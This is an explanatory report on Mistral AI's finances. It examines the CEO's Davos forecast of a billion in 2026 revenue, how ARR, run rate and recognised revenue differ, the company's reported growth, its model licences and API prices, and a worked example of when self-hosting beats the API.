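# Mistral AI's revenue, its customers and its forecast of €1 billion for 2026

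## What did Mistral forecast at Davos, and what kind of company is it?

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, summarise, translate or program. Three researchers founded it in Paris in 2023. It is now Europe's most valuable AI company, though the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic are many times its size. It sells mainly to large companies and public bodies.

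On 22 January 2026, Bloomberg Television asked Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, whether he had a revenue goal for the year. He was being interviewed at the World Economic Forum, the yearly gathering of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. "Yeah, we do," Mensch replied, according to the transcript on Dailymotion. "We should cross a billion by the end of the year."

He did not elaborate, and the interviewer moved on to capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, which for an AI company are mostly chips and data centres. Mensch expected that to be "around a billion" in 2026 too, so it would roughly equal revenue even if Mistral took in a full billion from customers. The money was for Mistral Compute, the company's project to build its own clusters of AI chips, partly in rented data centres. Mensch also said that Mistral was "in the process of doing a few"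 acquisitions and looking at others. Less than four weeks later it bought Koyeb, a Paris cloud start-up.

The revenue forecast was a single sentence in a conversation of nearly ten minutes, much of it about geopolitics. Bloomberg's article about the interview, quoted in Slashdot's *China Lagging in AI Is a 'Fairy Tale,' Mistral CEO Says*, opened with Mensch's views on China. The news agency AFP put the forecast in the headline of its report, which ran as Citizen Digital's *French AI firm Mistral expects Ksh.150 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026). AFP added that revenue on that scale would still leave Mistral far behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

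### From free models to corporate customers

Mensch worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, before he started Mistral. Guillaume Lample, now chief science officer, led the development of the Llama language models at Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI releases open-source language model with 7B parameters* (2023). Timothée Lacroix, the chief technology officer, also came from Meta. Mensch and Lample were in the same year at the École Polytechnique, the French engineering school, and Lacroix studied at the École normale supérieure.

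Sources differ slightly on when Mistral was founded. École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023) gives February 2023, SiliconANGLE gives May, and Mistral AI's own *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* gives April. The company dates its first employee's arrival to 5 June and its first funding round to 13 June. That round raised €105 million, when Mistral had no product and had employed staff for about a week. Mistral was less than three years old at the time of the Davos interview.

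Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use without payment. "7B" refers to the model's roughly seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone could download those parameters and run it on their own machines. Mistral built it in three months and reported that it beat every open model of up to 13 billion parameters on standard tests of English and code.

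Mistral AI explained why it gave models away in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), the post that accompanied its first release. It argued that companies would want models they could adapt to their own work and run on their own infrastructure, where private data would stay private. A closed model on another company's servers offers little adaptability or privacy. The post also promised a commercial line of "optimised proprietary models" that customers could install in their own data centres or private cloud accounts. Mistral had therefore planned paid products since its first release, and the free models also helped attract developers and companies who might buy them.

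The licence for an open-weight model can let people download it but still limit what they do with it. For example, Mistral Large 2, which the company released in 2024, was free for researchers, but businesses had to buy a licence to use it commercially, according to IBM's *What is Mistral AI?*.

Mistral adopted a more familiar way of charging on 11 December 2023, when it opened a test version of its API. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model that someone else runs, and customers usually pay by the amount of text the model handles. The service started with three text-generating models at different prices, plus one that converts text into numbers for use in search. Mistral had already released the two cheaper text models openly, so customers were paying to avoid running them themselves. Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023) introduced the strongest, mistral-medium, as a prototype,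 and it was available only through Mistral's servers.

That same month Mistral raised its second round of funding. The investors The Decoder listed included the bank BNP Paribas and the shipping company CMA CGM, and both now appear among the customers on Mistral's website. A large contract may be weaker evidence of demand when the customer is also an investor.

Mistral's turn towards large organisations became clear in February 2024, when it released Mistral Large, a flagship model whose parameters it did not publish. It sold access through its own platform and through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) described as its first distribution partner. Many big companies commit in advance to spending a certain amount on Azure, and Microsoft let them use that commitment to buy Mistral's models, so they could try the models without finding a new budget. Microsoft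 and Mistral also planned to explore training specialised models for selected customers, including European public bodies.

Mistral now presents itself as a supplier of "mission-critical AI for enterprises and governments", mainly in finance, manufacturing, defence, energy and the public sector. Its consumer chatbot, called Le Chat until it became Vibe in May 2026, is a small part of the business. In another interview at Davos, with the news outlet Axios, Mensch put the enterprise share of the business at 95 per cent. That figure comes from a third party's summary, Stellar Moments' *Arthur Mensch on Why AI's Real Value Lies in Customization, Not Models* (2026), so it is best treated as approximate.

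Mistral has continued to promote its open models. TIME (2026) noted that the company had made openness a business strategy while many leading AI companies were retreating from it, and that organisations with sensitive data like being able to run AI on their own infrastructure. When Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, it titled the announcement *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

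### Why the figures come from interviews

Mistral is a private company, so it does not have to publish the regular results and explanations that investors in a listed company expect. Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, reported that Mensch denied a stock-market listing was in preparation. At Davos ten months later, Mensch said that independence leads to a listing at some point, but that it was "very, very far away".

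Outsiders therefore know about Mistral's sales mostly from what its executives have said in interviews and funding announcements. These statements have some value as evidence, because executives who mislead investors about revenue take a serious risk, and the company's backers presumably see far more detailed figures than the public does. But an executive speaking in public can choose which number to give and when, and can leave out how it is defined.

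Mistral is not listed, so it has no duty to compare its result with its forecast in public. LightOn, a much smaller French AI company, joined the Paris stock exchange in November 2024. Soon afterwards it had to report that it had missed its revenue target for the year because customers had signed some contracts late. Zawya carried the news along with a figure for LightOn's annual recurring revenue, €1.2 million, and the shares fell by about 7 per cent that morning. French law does require companies of Mistral's size, listed or not, to file yearly accounts with the commercial court registry, so its sales for 2026 should eventually become public. But companies usually file months after the year ends, and they need not use the accounts to explain a target that an executive gave in an interview.

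### Four ways to count one contract

The choice of number matters a good deal, because people in the technology business use "revenue" loosely for at least four different things.

Recognised revenue is the sales figure in a company's accounts for goods and services it delivered in a given period, such as a calendar year. It does not yet include money that customers have promised for later years. A run rate is the revenue from a recent short period, usually a month, scaled up to a full year. Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is the yearly value, at one moment, of the contracts and subscriptions that a company expects to continue. Total contract value is everything a customer has committed to pay over the life of a contract, often several years.

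Suppose a bank signs a five-year contract with an AI supplier on 1 October for €50 million, an average of €10 million a year. The supplier spends October installing the system and earns nothing. In November and December only some of the bank's staff use it, and the supplier delivers €0.5 million of service each month. On 31 December the supplier could describe this deal in any of the following ways.

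| Measure | What goes into it | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue for the year | Two months of service at €0.5 million | €1 million |
| Run rate | December's €0.5 million, times twelve | €6 million |
| ARR | One average year of the contract | €10 million |
| Total contract value | All five years | €50 million |

All of these figures are true, though the largest is fifty times the smallest. Recognised revenue can understate the business of a young company. Here it is €1 million, although the supplier is already delivering service at a rate of €6 million a year. The run rate corrects for this but assumes that the chosen month was typical. If the bank had also paid a one-off €1 million for staff training in December, a run rate that carelessly included that payment would be €18 million.

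ARR should exclude one-off fees, since they do not recur, but companies define it differently. A cautious supplier might count only the service the bank was using in December and report €6 million, while a bolder one might report €10 million. Many API customers pay for what they use and have made no further commitment, so the supplier has to judge how much of this month's spending will continue.

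### What "a billion by the end of the year" could mean

Mensch did not say which measure of revenue he meant. The interviewer had asked for a revenue goal "for this year", so the natural reading is that Mistral would earn a total of one billion euros between January and December 2026. AFP's journalists understood him that way and wrote that the company should top one billion euros in revenue "this year".

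His own words were "by the end of the year", though, and those fit a yearly rate just as well. On that reading, Mistral's monthly sales or running contracts would be worth €1 billion over twelve months by December. Mistral's other revenue figures give this reading some support. Maddyness, a start-up news site, compared the forecast with the last figure Mistral had given, €300 million in September 2025, which was ARR. TIME's figure for early 2026, $400 million, was also annualised, and the company's later target of $1 billion was explicitly for ARR. The chief executive usually talks about revenue as a rate, so he may well have done the same when a television interviewer asked about the year.

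A fast-growing company can reach €1 billion in ARR or run rate much more easily than €1 billion in calendar-year revenue. The calendar-year total includes the weaker months at the start of the year, so Mistral could earn €1 billion within 2026 only if its sales were running well above €1 billion a year by December. To reach €1 billion in ARR or run rate, it would only need to hit that annual pace before the year ends, regardless of its earlier sales.

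Mensch also didn't name a currency, which is a smaller uncertainty. A billion dollars would be more than a tenth less than a billion euros. He probably meant euros, because AFP reported the forecast in euros, and when the interviewer mistakenly put the company's capital spending at "one trillion euros" a moment later, Mensch corrected the amount but not the currency.

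## How fast has Mistral's revenue grown, and what would reaching a billion require?

Mensch says Mistral's sales were running at about $20 million a year in early 2025 and more than $400 million a year in early 2026. Since February 2026, the company has said it aims to reach $1 billion (about €860 million) of ARR by the end of the year. That target is much lower than earning €1 billion within 2026, which is the natural reading of the Davos forecast. If ARR rises steadily to the target, Mistral will earn only about €560 million in 2026.

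None of the public revenue figures comes from filed accounts. They also mix dollars with euros and run rates with annual recurring revenue, so some of the apparent jumps and pauses in Mistral's growth may come from differences in how revenue was measured.

### The figures since 2023

The only revenue figures for 2023 and 2024 are outside estimates, and they are poorly sourced. Latka's *Mistral AI revenue, valuation & funding*, a page in a database of software companies, lists $10 million for December 2023 and $42 million for December 2024 but gives no source for either. PYMNTS's *Mistral Debuts Corporate Chatbot Amid Threefold Rise in Revenue* repeats a figure of $30 million for 2024 from a Reuters story, which attributed it to "at least one account".

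Mensch began to talk about growth in 2025, at first only in multiples. In March he told Fortune (2025) that revenue had risen 25-fold in a year, but he would not give the starting or ending figure. On 7 May Mistral launched a version of its chatbot for companies, and Mensch told journalists, "In the last 100 days we have tripled our business." Mukherjee quoted him in Reuters' *French startup Mistral launches chatbot for companies, triples revenue in 100 days* (2025). "Business" could mean revenue, as in the headline, but a chief executive might also use the word for newly signed contracts.

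In the summer, the Financial Times reported that Mistral had probably passed $100 million in annual sales and had recently signed contracts worth several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth*. The figure of €300 million in annual recurring revenue, which Maddyness later compared with the Davos forecast, dates from September.

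The best-defined figure comes from an interview with Mensch that the Financial Times published on 11 February 2026. He put the run rate at "north of $400 million", against $20 million a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* adds that he based it on the previous month's sales. So Mistral's sales were a little over $33 million in January 2026, compared with less than $2 million a month at the start of 2025. The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year* also reports a target from the interview of $1 billion in ARR by the end of 2026.

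Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, repeated that target on 8 September 2026, the day the company announced its €3 billion funding round. Mistral was "on track" to meet it, according to Landauro and Howcroft's Reuters report, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. The table lists these figures in order, with some further outside estimates. Conversions here and below use the exchange rate printed under the Reuters report, €0.8603 to the dollar. They are approximate because the rate moved over the period.

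| Date | Figure | Measure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $10 million | Outside estimate, described as ARR | Latka, no source recorded |
| 2024 | $30 million | Outside estimate of the year's revenue | PYMNTS, citing Reuters |
| December 2024 | $42 million | Outside estimate, described as ARR | Latka, no source recorded |
| Early 2025 | $20 million | Run rate | Mensch, looking back in February 2026 |
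| March 2025 | $60 million | Outside estimate, described as ARR | Latka, crediting TechCrunch |
| March 2025 | 25 times the level a year before | Revenue, no amount given | Mensch, to Fortune |
| May 2025 | Three times the level of late January | "Business", no amount given | Mensch, quoted by Mukherjee |
| Mid-2025 | Probably over $100 million | Annual sales | Financial Times, via The Decoder |
| September 2025 | €300 million (about $350 million) | ARR | Maddyness |
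| November 2025 | $100 million | Outside estimate, described as ARR | Latka, crediting TechCrunch |
| February 2026 | Over $400 million | Run rate, from January's sales | Mensch, to the Financial Times |
| September 2026 | "On track" for $1 billion by year-end | ARR | Bergqvist, to Landauro and Howcroft |

As of early December 2026, Bergqvist's statement appears to be the company's latest on revenue, and it gives a target but no current figure. Mistral AI did not disclose its revenue when it announced the September funding round. Latka updated its page on 30 October, but its latest revenue figure was still the one from February.

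The $400 million figure is less well confirmed than the number of sources suggests. *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, Asplund's analysis for the research firm Sacra, estimates ARR of $400 million in January 2026, up about twentyfold from about $20 million. Mensch gave the Financial Times the same numbers, so the estimate probably isn't independent of that interview. It also relabels a run rate as ARR. Latka's figure of $100 million for November 2025 looks like an older number with a newer date, because the Financial Times had reported sales above that level months earlier. Latka's figure would also mean that Mistral's revenue quadrupled in about two months.

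The timing of these figures is another reason for some caution. Mensch made his "tripled" claim alongside a product launch. He gave the $400 million figure on the day Mistral announced a €1.2 billion investment in Swedish data centres (Sharecast News, 2026). The €300 million figure dates from the month of the €1.7 billion funding round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Companies like to publish good numbers when they already have people's attention, and nobody outside Mistral knows what the figures were between those announcements.

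### Was the starting point really $20 million?

The claim of twentyfold growth depends as much on the $20 million figure as on the $400 million one, and the $20 million is harder to reconcile with the other figures.

If Mistral earned $30 million in 2024 and was growing quickly, its run rate should have been well above $30 million by the end of the year. Yet Mensch put it at just $20 million in early 2025. The two figures would mean that sales fell sharply over the winter, which nobody reported. Perhaps the $30 million estimate was too high. It may also have included large one-off licence payments, which would raise the 2024 total but not sales the following January. Mensch could see the accounts, so his figure deserves more weight, but he also had a reason to choose a low month for comparison, because a smaller base makes growth look faster.

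How many times revenue has multiplied depends heavily on the starting figure. Growth to $400 million is twentyfold from $20 million, about thirteenfold from $30 million and less than tenfold from $42 million. Latka reports growth of 567 per cent in the year to February 2026, a little under sevenfold, because it starts from its own figure of $60 million for March 2025.

That $60 million is roughly consistent with Mensch's account. If the run rate was $20 million on 27 January, a hundred days before 7 May 2025, and sales then tripled, it would have reached $60 million by early May, not long after Latka's reading. Both accounts could therefore be broadly right, and the choice between a January and a spring baseline would explain most of the gap between "twentyfold" and "sevenfold".

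Mensch's earlier figure of 25-fold growth in the year to March 2025 also supports a low base. If that figure is right and revenue had reached between $20 million and $60 million, the rate in early 2024 was between $0.8 million and $2.4 million, which is believable for a company that had only just begun to sell its models. Latka's oldest figure, $10 million for December 2023, is hard to reconcile with this growth and best ignored, since 25 times that would be $250 million.

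Mistral's early growth multiples were high mostly because the company was so small. A company with sales of $1 million a year can grow 25-fold by signing a handful of large customers, but one with sales of $400 million would have to reach $10 billion to grow as much.

### From €300 million in September to $400 million in February

The oddest part of the record is the slow growth from autumn 2025. ARR was €300 million in September, or about $350 million, and five months later Mensch gave a run rate of just over $400 million. That is a rise of about 15 per cent in dollars, or less than 3 per cent a month, whereas growing twentyfold in a year takes about 28 per cent a month.

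Growth before September, by contrast, looks strangely fast. If the run rate was about $60 million in early May, it had to grow almost sixfold in four months to reach $350 million, or roughly 55 per cent a month. On these numbers, Mistral's growth sped up sharply over the summer and then almost stopped.

Some of the pause may come from rounding. "North of $400 million" is a minimum, and if the true figure was $450 million, growth over the five months would be about 5 per cent a month. That is still slow for a company advertising twentyfold growth in a year. A run rate is also based on a single month, and January could have been a poor one.

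A difference in measures explains more. The February figure was a run rate, whereas the September figure was ARR, and Maddyness did not say how Mistral calculated it. If ARR included contracts that customers had barely begun to use, like the bank's in the earlier example, many new contracts signed in the summer would have raised it immediately, while monthly sales would not have caught up until the winter. The Financial Times reported that Mistral signed large contracts around that time.

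If that explanation is right, actual sales may have grown fairly smoothly. A run rate that started at $20 million in February 2025 and rose by 28 per cent a month would have been about $115 million in September. That is a third of the reported ARR, but not far from the Financial Times's "over $100 million" in the summer.

The reported contracts may explain only part of the rise in ARR from $100 million to $350 million. "Several hundred million dollars" was presumably their total value. If that came to $500 million over four years, the contracts would have added $125 million to ARR, about half of the increase. To cover the rest, Mistral would have needed shorter contracts or many more of them by September.

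Growth may also have really slowed. Mensch's February interview does not rule this out, because a company can truthfully report twentyfold growth for a year even if most of it came in the first seven months. But a slowdown would not explain the sudden climb over the summer, whereas the difference between ARR and run rate helps explain both the climb and the apparent slowdown. That difference is the likelier explanation, though nobody can confirm it until Mistral defines its ARR or publishes both measures for the same month.

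This matters for the forecast because the year-end target is also in ARR. The target of $1 billion in December 2026 may therefore be better compared with the $350 million of September 2025 than with the $400 million run rate of February. On that basis, Mistral has to grow by about 7 per cent a month for almost sixteen months. If its ARR includes contracts that customers have hardly started to use, it could also reach the target well before its annualised monthly sales reach $1 billion.

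### What Mistral probably earned in 2025

Mensch's claim of twentyfold growth referred to Mistral's run rate, though press reports often shortened this to "revenue". Revenue for the whole of 2025 must have been far below $400 million, since Mistral sold much less for most of the year than it did at the end.

If Mistral's run rate rose by the same percentage every month, from $20 million at the start of January 2025 to $400 million at the end of December, its revenue for the year would have been roughly $127 million, or €109 million.

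The total would be higher if the €300 million figure from September accurately reflected sales at the time. On that path, the run rate stays at $20 million until late January, triples by early May, reaches $350 million in early September and rises slowly to $400 million by the end of the year. Revenue for 2025 would then be about $180 million, or a little over €155 million. The 2025 accounts, when they become public, should show which of the two paths is more accurate.

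If Mensch's Davos forecast referred to calendar-year revenue, these estimates imply that €1 billion would be six to nine times Mistral's 2025 revenue.

### What growth does $1 billion of ARR require?

Starting from the figure in the February interview, Mistral had to multiply its yearly rate of revenue by 2.5 between 11 February and 31 December, which means growing about 9 per cent a month. This calculation treats run rate and ARR as the same thing and assumes a starting figure of exactly $400 million, though Mensch said it was higher.

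Nine per cent a month is less than a third of the pace Mensch had just reported for the previous year. If Mistral had kept growing by 28 per cent a month, it would have passed $1 billion in early June 2026. Mensch was therefore forecasting a sharp slowdown in percentage growth, which is normal as a company gets larger. But if Mistral had continued at the autumn's apparent rate of less than 3 per cent a month, it would have ended 2026 at only about $530 million.

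| Monthly growth from February 2026 | Yearly rate at the end of December |
|---|---|
| 2.7 per cent, the apparent pace from September 2025 to February 2026 | About $530 million |
| 9 per cent | About $1 billion |
| 28 per cent, the pace of a twentyfold year | About $5.6 billion |

The target looks harder in dollars than in percentages. Over the year to February 2026, Mistral added about $380 million to its run rate, an average of $32 million a month. To reach $1 billion, it had to add another $600 million in less time, or about $57 million a month. It therefore had to win new business almost twice as fast as in its best year, even as its percentage growth rate fell by two-thirds. Monthly sales had to rise from $33 million in January to about $83 million in December.

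Customer growth alone would not get Mistral to €1 billion. Mistral had more than 100 large enterprise customers in February, according to PYMNTS, and more than 125 in September, according to Mistral AI. That is an increase of around a quarter, though both figures are minimums. On a steady path to the target, ARR should have risen by about 80 per cent over the same months. For that to happen, existing customers would have had to spend much more, or the new ones would have had to be unusually large. Mistral also sells computing capacity, and long commitments for that could raise ARR without adding many customers.

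Bergqvist's "on track" in September is useful but loose evidence. If growth had been steady since February, ARR would have been about $725 million when he spoke, but he gave no number. A finance chief could also say "on track" with ARR at $600 million if a few big contracts were due to be signed in the autumn, or if signed contracts were due to start before the end of December. Bergqvist also told Landauro and Howcroft that Mistral was Europe's fastest-growing company, again without a figure. Still, he spoke on the day Mistral announced €3 billion of new funding, when investors had presumably just seen the detailed accounts, so he had good reason not to exaggerate.

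His statement also shows that Mistral's growth had slowed since 2025. If Mistral had still been growing by 28 per cent a month, it would have passed $1 billion three months earlier, and its finance chief would surely have mentioned it.

### How much would Mistral earn in 2026 if it hit the target?

How much Mistral would earn in 2026 on the way to $1 billion of ARR depends on the path it takes.

The simplest assumption is that the yearly rate starts at $400 million on 1 January, ends at $1 billion on 31 December and grows by the same percentage each month in between. It also helps to assume that Mistral's sales match its ARR at every point. For steady percentage growth, the revenue earned over the year is the increase in the rate divided by the natural logarithm of the growth multiple:

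(1,000 − 400) ÷ ln(2.5) = 600 ÷ 0.916 ≈ 655

The result is $655 million, or about €563 million. Adding up revenue quarter by quarter gives the same total. Each quarter's revenue is roughly a fourth of the average yearly rate during those three months.

| Quarter of 2026 | Yearly rate at the start | Yearly rate at the end | Revenue earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $400 million | $503 million | $112 million |
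| April to June | $503 million | $632 million | $141 million |
| July to September | $632 million | $795 million | $178 million |
| October to December | $795 million | $1,000 million | $223 million |

If revenue grows by the same percentage every month, more than a third of the year's total arrives in the last quarter, so the total is sensitive to delays. If the annualized rate stayed at $400 million until the end of September and grew only in the final three months, Mistral would earn about $465 million, or €400 million. If the rate rose by the same number of dollars every month, revenue would be $700 million, or about €600 million. Starting at $450 million instead of $400 million would add only about $35 million to the total under steady percentage growth.

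All of these results fall far short of €1 billion, and no reasonable change to the growth path would close the gap if annualized revenue stays below $1 billion until the end of December.

To earn €1 billion within 2026, Mistral would need total sales of $1.16 billion. Starting from $400 million and growing steadily, it would have to end the year at a rate of about $2.55 billion, more than six times where it began. The four possible meanings of "a billion" in 2026 therefore describe very different companies:

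| Meaning of "a billion" | Yearly rate needed in December | Multiple of $400 million | Revenue earned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of ARR | $1 billion | 2.5 | €563 million |
| €1 billion of ARR | $1.16 billion | 2.9 | €615 million |
| $1 billion earned in the year | $2.02 billion | 5.0 | €860 million |
| €1 billion earned in the year | $2.55 billion | 6.4 | €1 billion |

Bergqvist's statement in September that Mistral was on track for $1 billion of ARR makes the two larger meanings very unlikely. For either to be right, Mistral would need more than €400 million of one-off income, which counts as revenue but not towards ARR, and neither Mensch nor Bergqvist has mentioned anything on that scale.

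### Dollars or euros?

Mensch named no currency at Davos but probably meant euros. In the Financial Times interview less than three weeks later, the target was $1 billion, about €140 million less than €1 billion. Landauro and Howcroft also reported the target in dollars but gave the size of the funding round and the valuation in euros, so Bergqvist probably named dollars himself. In *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round*, a Euronews report, Mealha wrote only that Mistral expected to pass "a billion" in ARR. The company's other sums in that article are in euros, so a reader could easily take the target to be €1 billion.

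Mensch's public statements don't show whether Mistral lowered its goal between January and February or he meant dollars and ARR from the start.

If both targets refer to ARR, it makes only a modest difference whether the billion is in dollars or euros. From the February run rate, Mistral would need to grow by about 10.6 per cent a month to reach €1 billion, compared with about 9 per cent for $1 billion. If it reached $1 billion of ARR at the end of December and kept growing at about 9 per cent a month, it would pass €1 billion before the end of February 2027.

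## What does Mistral sell, and how does each product bring in money?

Mistral sells licences to run its models, access to models it runs itself, subscriptions to its assistant Vibe, tools for building AI agents and custom models, and the work of its engineers. It also rents out computing capacity, a newer business with much higher costs. The company has not published how much revenue each of these brings in.

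The best public clue to Mistral's revenue mix is from August 2026, when the company wrote in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* that most customers run its models "inside their own data centers and cloud environments". These customers buy their own chips or rent them from a cloud provider, so Mistral doesn't pay for the computing. Anthropic, by contrast, doesn't give customers its models' parameters to run themselves, according to Sacra's investor profile *Mistral*. Mistral's statement doesn't show how much revenue these customers bring in, and a few heavy users of Mistral's own servers could still bring in more than all the others.

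| Product | What the customer pays for | Who pays for the computing | How steady the income is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for a self-hosted model | A yearly fee | The customer | Steady until renewal |
| API | The amount of text processed | Mistral | Rises and falls with use |
| Vibe | A monthly fee per user | Mistral, on the standard plans | Fairly steady, but easy to cancel |
| Studio | Model use, plus a charge for each tool | Mistral | Rises and falls with use |
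| Forge | A platform licence and optional data services | The customer, if it trains on its own chips | Licence recurs, projects end |
| Engineers sent to customers | Their work | Depends on the project | Ends with the project |

### Which models are free, and who needs a licence?

A customer that hosts a model itself receives the parameters and the software to run them. According to Sacra, companies pay a yearly licence fee for packages they install on their own clusters, typically with four or more high-end Nvidia chips. Mistral doesn't publish the fee. Once a model exists, each additional licence costs Mistral very little apart from sales and support.

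Mistral can charge for permission only where a model's public licence doesn't already give it away. The terms vary a lot between models:

| Model | Licence | Who must pay to run it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Small 4, Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT | Companies with large revenue |
| Large 4 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Companies that sell access to models |
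| Codestral, for programming | Commercial | Businesses |

Mistral's labels make it hard to tell which models companies can use freely. Aalborg University's *Models and Pricing*, a guide for its staff and students, explains "Open" in Mistral's catalogue as meaning Apache 2.0, but Mistral also puts that label on Medium 3.5, which large companies can't use freely. In the questions and answers on its *Pricing* page, Mistral gives Mistral 7B as an example of an Apache model, then writes that commercial deployments need a Mistral licence. Apache 2.0 has no such condition, so a bank can run Large 3 under it for its whole workforce without paying Mistral.

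Mistral began to restrict some models in 2024. When it released Codestral that year, it complained that partners were building "high-margin products" with its models, sometimes doing little for Mistral's own success. It responded with a licence that allowed research and other non-commercial use but required businesses to pay.

The modified MIT licence is more generous, since it lets small companies use a model commercially for free. Under Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), a company loses all rights to the model if its worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month. The limit also applies to versions that others have adapted. A company above the limit can ask Mistral for a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse, or use the model on Mistral's servers. VentureBeat's *Mistral launches powerful Devstral 2 coding model including open source* pointed out that the ban also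 covers internal use.

The licence's limit of $20 million in monthly revenue equals $240 million a year, so start-ups and most medium-sized firms pay nothing, while almost any big bank or manufacturer has to negotiate. This limit is sensible for a company that sells mainly to large organisations, because small firms would have paid little anyway and some of them will grow. NVIDIA's technical guide, *Mistral Medium 3.5*, gives the limit as $20 million a year, which would affect far more companies. This is probably an error, because the licence text refers to monthly revenue.

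Mistral changed its approach again in October 2026 with its flagship, Large 4. Any company, whatever its revenue, can run Large 4 internally for free and can build it into products it sells. But businesses that offer "Model as a Service", meaning they let outsiders send their own requests to a hosted model, need a licence from Mistral for every commercial use. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, noted that the boundary is unclear for products whose users can type almost anything.

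So a large insurer has to pay to run Medium 3.5 on its own machines but not to run the newer and much bigger Large 4. Some licence customers may notice this when their contracts come up for renewal. Competition is probably the reason for the change, since it is hard to charge for a licence when stronger models are available to download. On an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Cornelißen reported 26 points for Large 4 and 32 each for two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3.

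### What do paying customers get that free users don't?

Free users get the model's parameters and very little else. Mistral supplies the model covered by its modified MIT licence "as is", with no warranty, and accepts no liability. A hobbyist can accept those terms, but a bank that uses a model to answer customers usually wants someone to call at night, and its regulator may want to know who provides that support.

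Mistral's Enterprise plan offers dedicated support, private deployment, custom models, the records of user activity that auditors need, and service-level agreements, which are contractual promises on matters such as uptime and response times. Customers who host models themselves also have to keep them up to date. For example, Mistral has said it will tighten Large 4's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks over the coming months, but Cornelißen noted that these customers will benefit only if they install the new versions.

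Mistral keeps most of these prices private. The closest public figure is in its API price list, *Pricing*, which offers "Enterprise APIs" with regional data controls, service guarantees, higher usage limits and premium support for 75 per cent more than the normal rate. The underlying models are the same, so Mistral presumably expects some large customers to pay the extra for these additions alone.

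### The API

API customers pay by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Mistral charges separately for input, the text sent to a model, and output, the text it generates. Output costs several times more because the model has to produce it one token at a time.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small 4 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
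| Large 4 | $0.70 | $2.10 |
| Medium 3.5 | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | $1.40 | $4.40 |

Despite its name, Medium 3.5 costs more than Large 4. Medium 3.5 uses all of its 128 billion parameters for every token. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 52 billion of them for each token, so it needs less computation.

Mistral makes its own models, but since August it has also sold access to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai publishes the model's parameters, so Mistral can run it in Europe and charge customers who want to use it without sending data to China. Those customers are paying Mistral for computing and reliability.

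Mistral charges for some other services by the page or by the minute. Reading scanned documents costs $4 per thousand pages, so a bank with ten million archived pages would pay $40,000. Transcribing recorded speech costs $0.003 a minute.

Mistral pays for the chips and electricity that run its models, and it profits only if processing a million tokens costs less than it charges for them. Prices have tended to fall. Large 3 costs 75 per cent less than Large 2 did, according to Spheron's *Mistral API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs*, so Mistral has to sell four times as many tokens to bring in the same money. When it previewed Large 4 in early October, Mistral listed it at $1.36 for input and $4.18 for output but charged half that. When it released the parameters three weeks later, it cut the list price to roughly the discounted level.

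API income is also the least predictable. Customers can move to another supplier by changing a few lines of code, and they can cut their bills without leaving. Mistral takes 50 per cent off for work that can wait to be processed in batches, and up to 90 per cent off input that a customer sends repeatedly. Customers buy API credits in advance, according to Metronome's *Mistral AI* (2026), an index of software pricing. Mistral therefore gets the cash early but can recognise the revenue only as customers use the credits.

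### When is a licence cheaper than the API?

Suppose an insurer wants Medium 3.5 to read 500,000 claims letters a month and draft a reply to each one. Each letter, with the instructions and the relevant policy, takes 3,200 tokens, and each reply takes 800. The insurer needs 1.6 billion input tokens and 400 million output tokens a month, or 2 billion altogether.

Through the API, the monthly bill is:

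(1,600 × $1.50) + (400 × $7.50) = $2,400 + $3,000 = $5,400

That is $64,800 a year, or an average of $2.70 per million tokens.

The insurer could instead run the model itself. Because its revenue is well over $20 million a month, it would need a commercial licence. Mistral publishes no price for one, so the $200,000 a year used here is an assumption. According to Nvidia, the model fits on a single server of H200 chips, and Mistral's example set-up uses eight chips. Another assumed $150,000 a year covers electricity, staff time to look after the server, and the server's price spread over its useful life. The total is $350,000 a year, however many letters the insurer processes.

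At 500,000 letters, the API is cheaper by more than $285,000 a year. The licence starts to win when the yearly API bill passes $350,000:

$350,000 ÷ $2.70 ≈ 129,600 million tokens a year, or 10.8 billion a month

To break even, the insurer would need to handle about 2.7 million letters a month, more than five times its actual volume. This assumes that one server can keep up. Those letters come to 10.8 billion tokens a month, or about 4,100 a second if they are spread evenly over day and night. If they all have to be processed during office hours, the rate is around 17,000 a second, and the insurer would probably need a second server. That would raise the break-even point to about 15.4 billion tokens a month.

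The result also depends on the assumed licence fee and on which API price the insurer would otherwise pay:

| Comparison | Yearly cost of self-hosting | API price per million tokens | Break-even volume per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium 3.5, normal API price | $350,000 | $2.70 | 10.8 billion tokens |
| The same, with a $1 million licence | $1,150,000 | $2.70 | 35.5 billion |
| The same, against the API with the 75 per cent enterprise surcharge | $350,000 | $4.73 | 6.2 billion |
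| The same, against the half-price batch rate | $350,000 | $1.35 | 21.6 billion |
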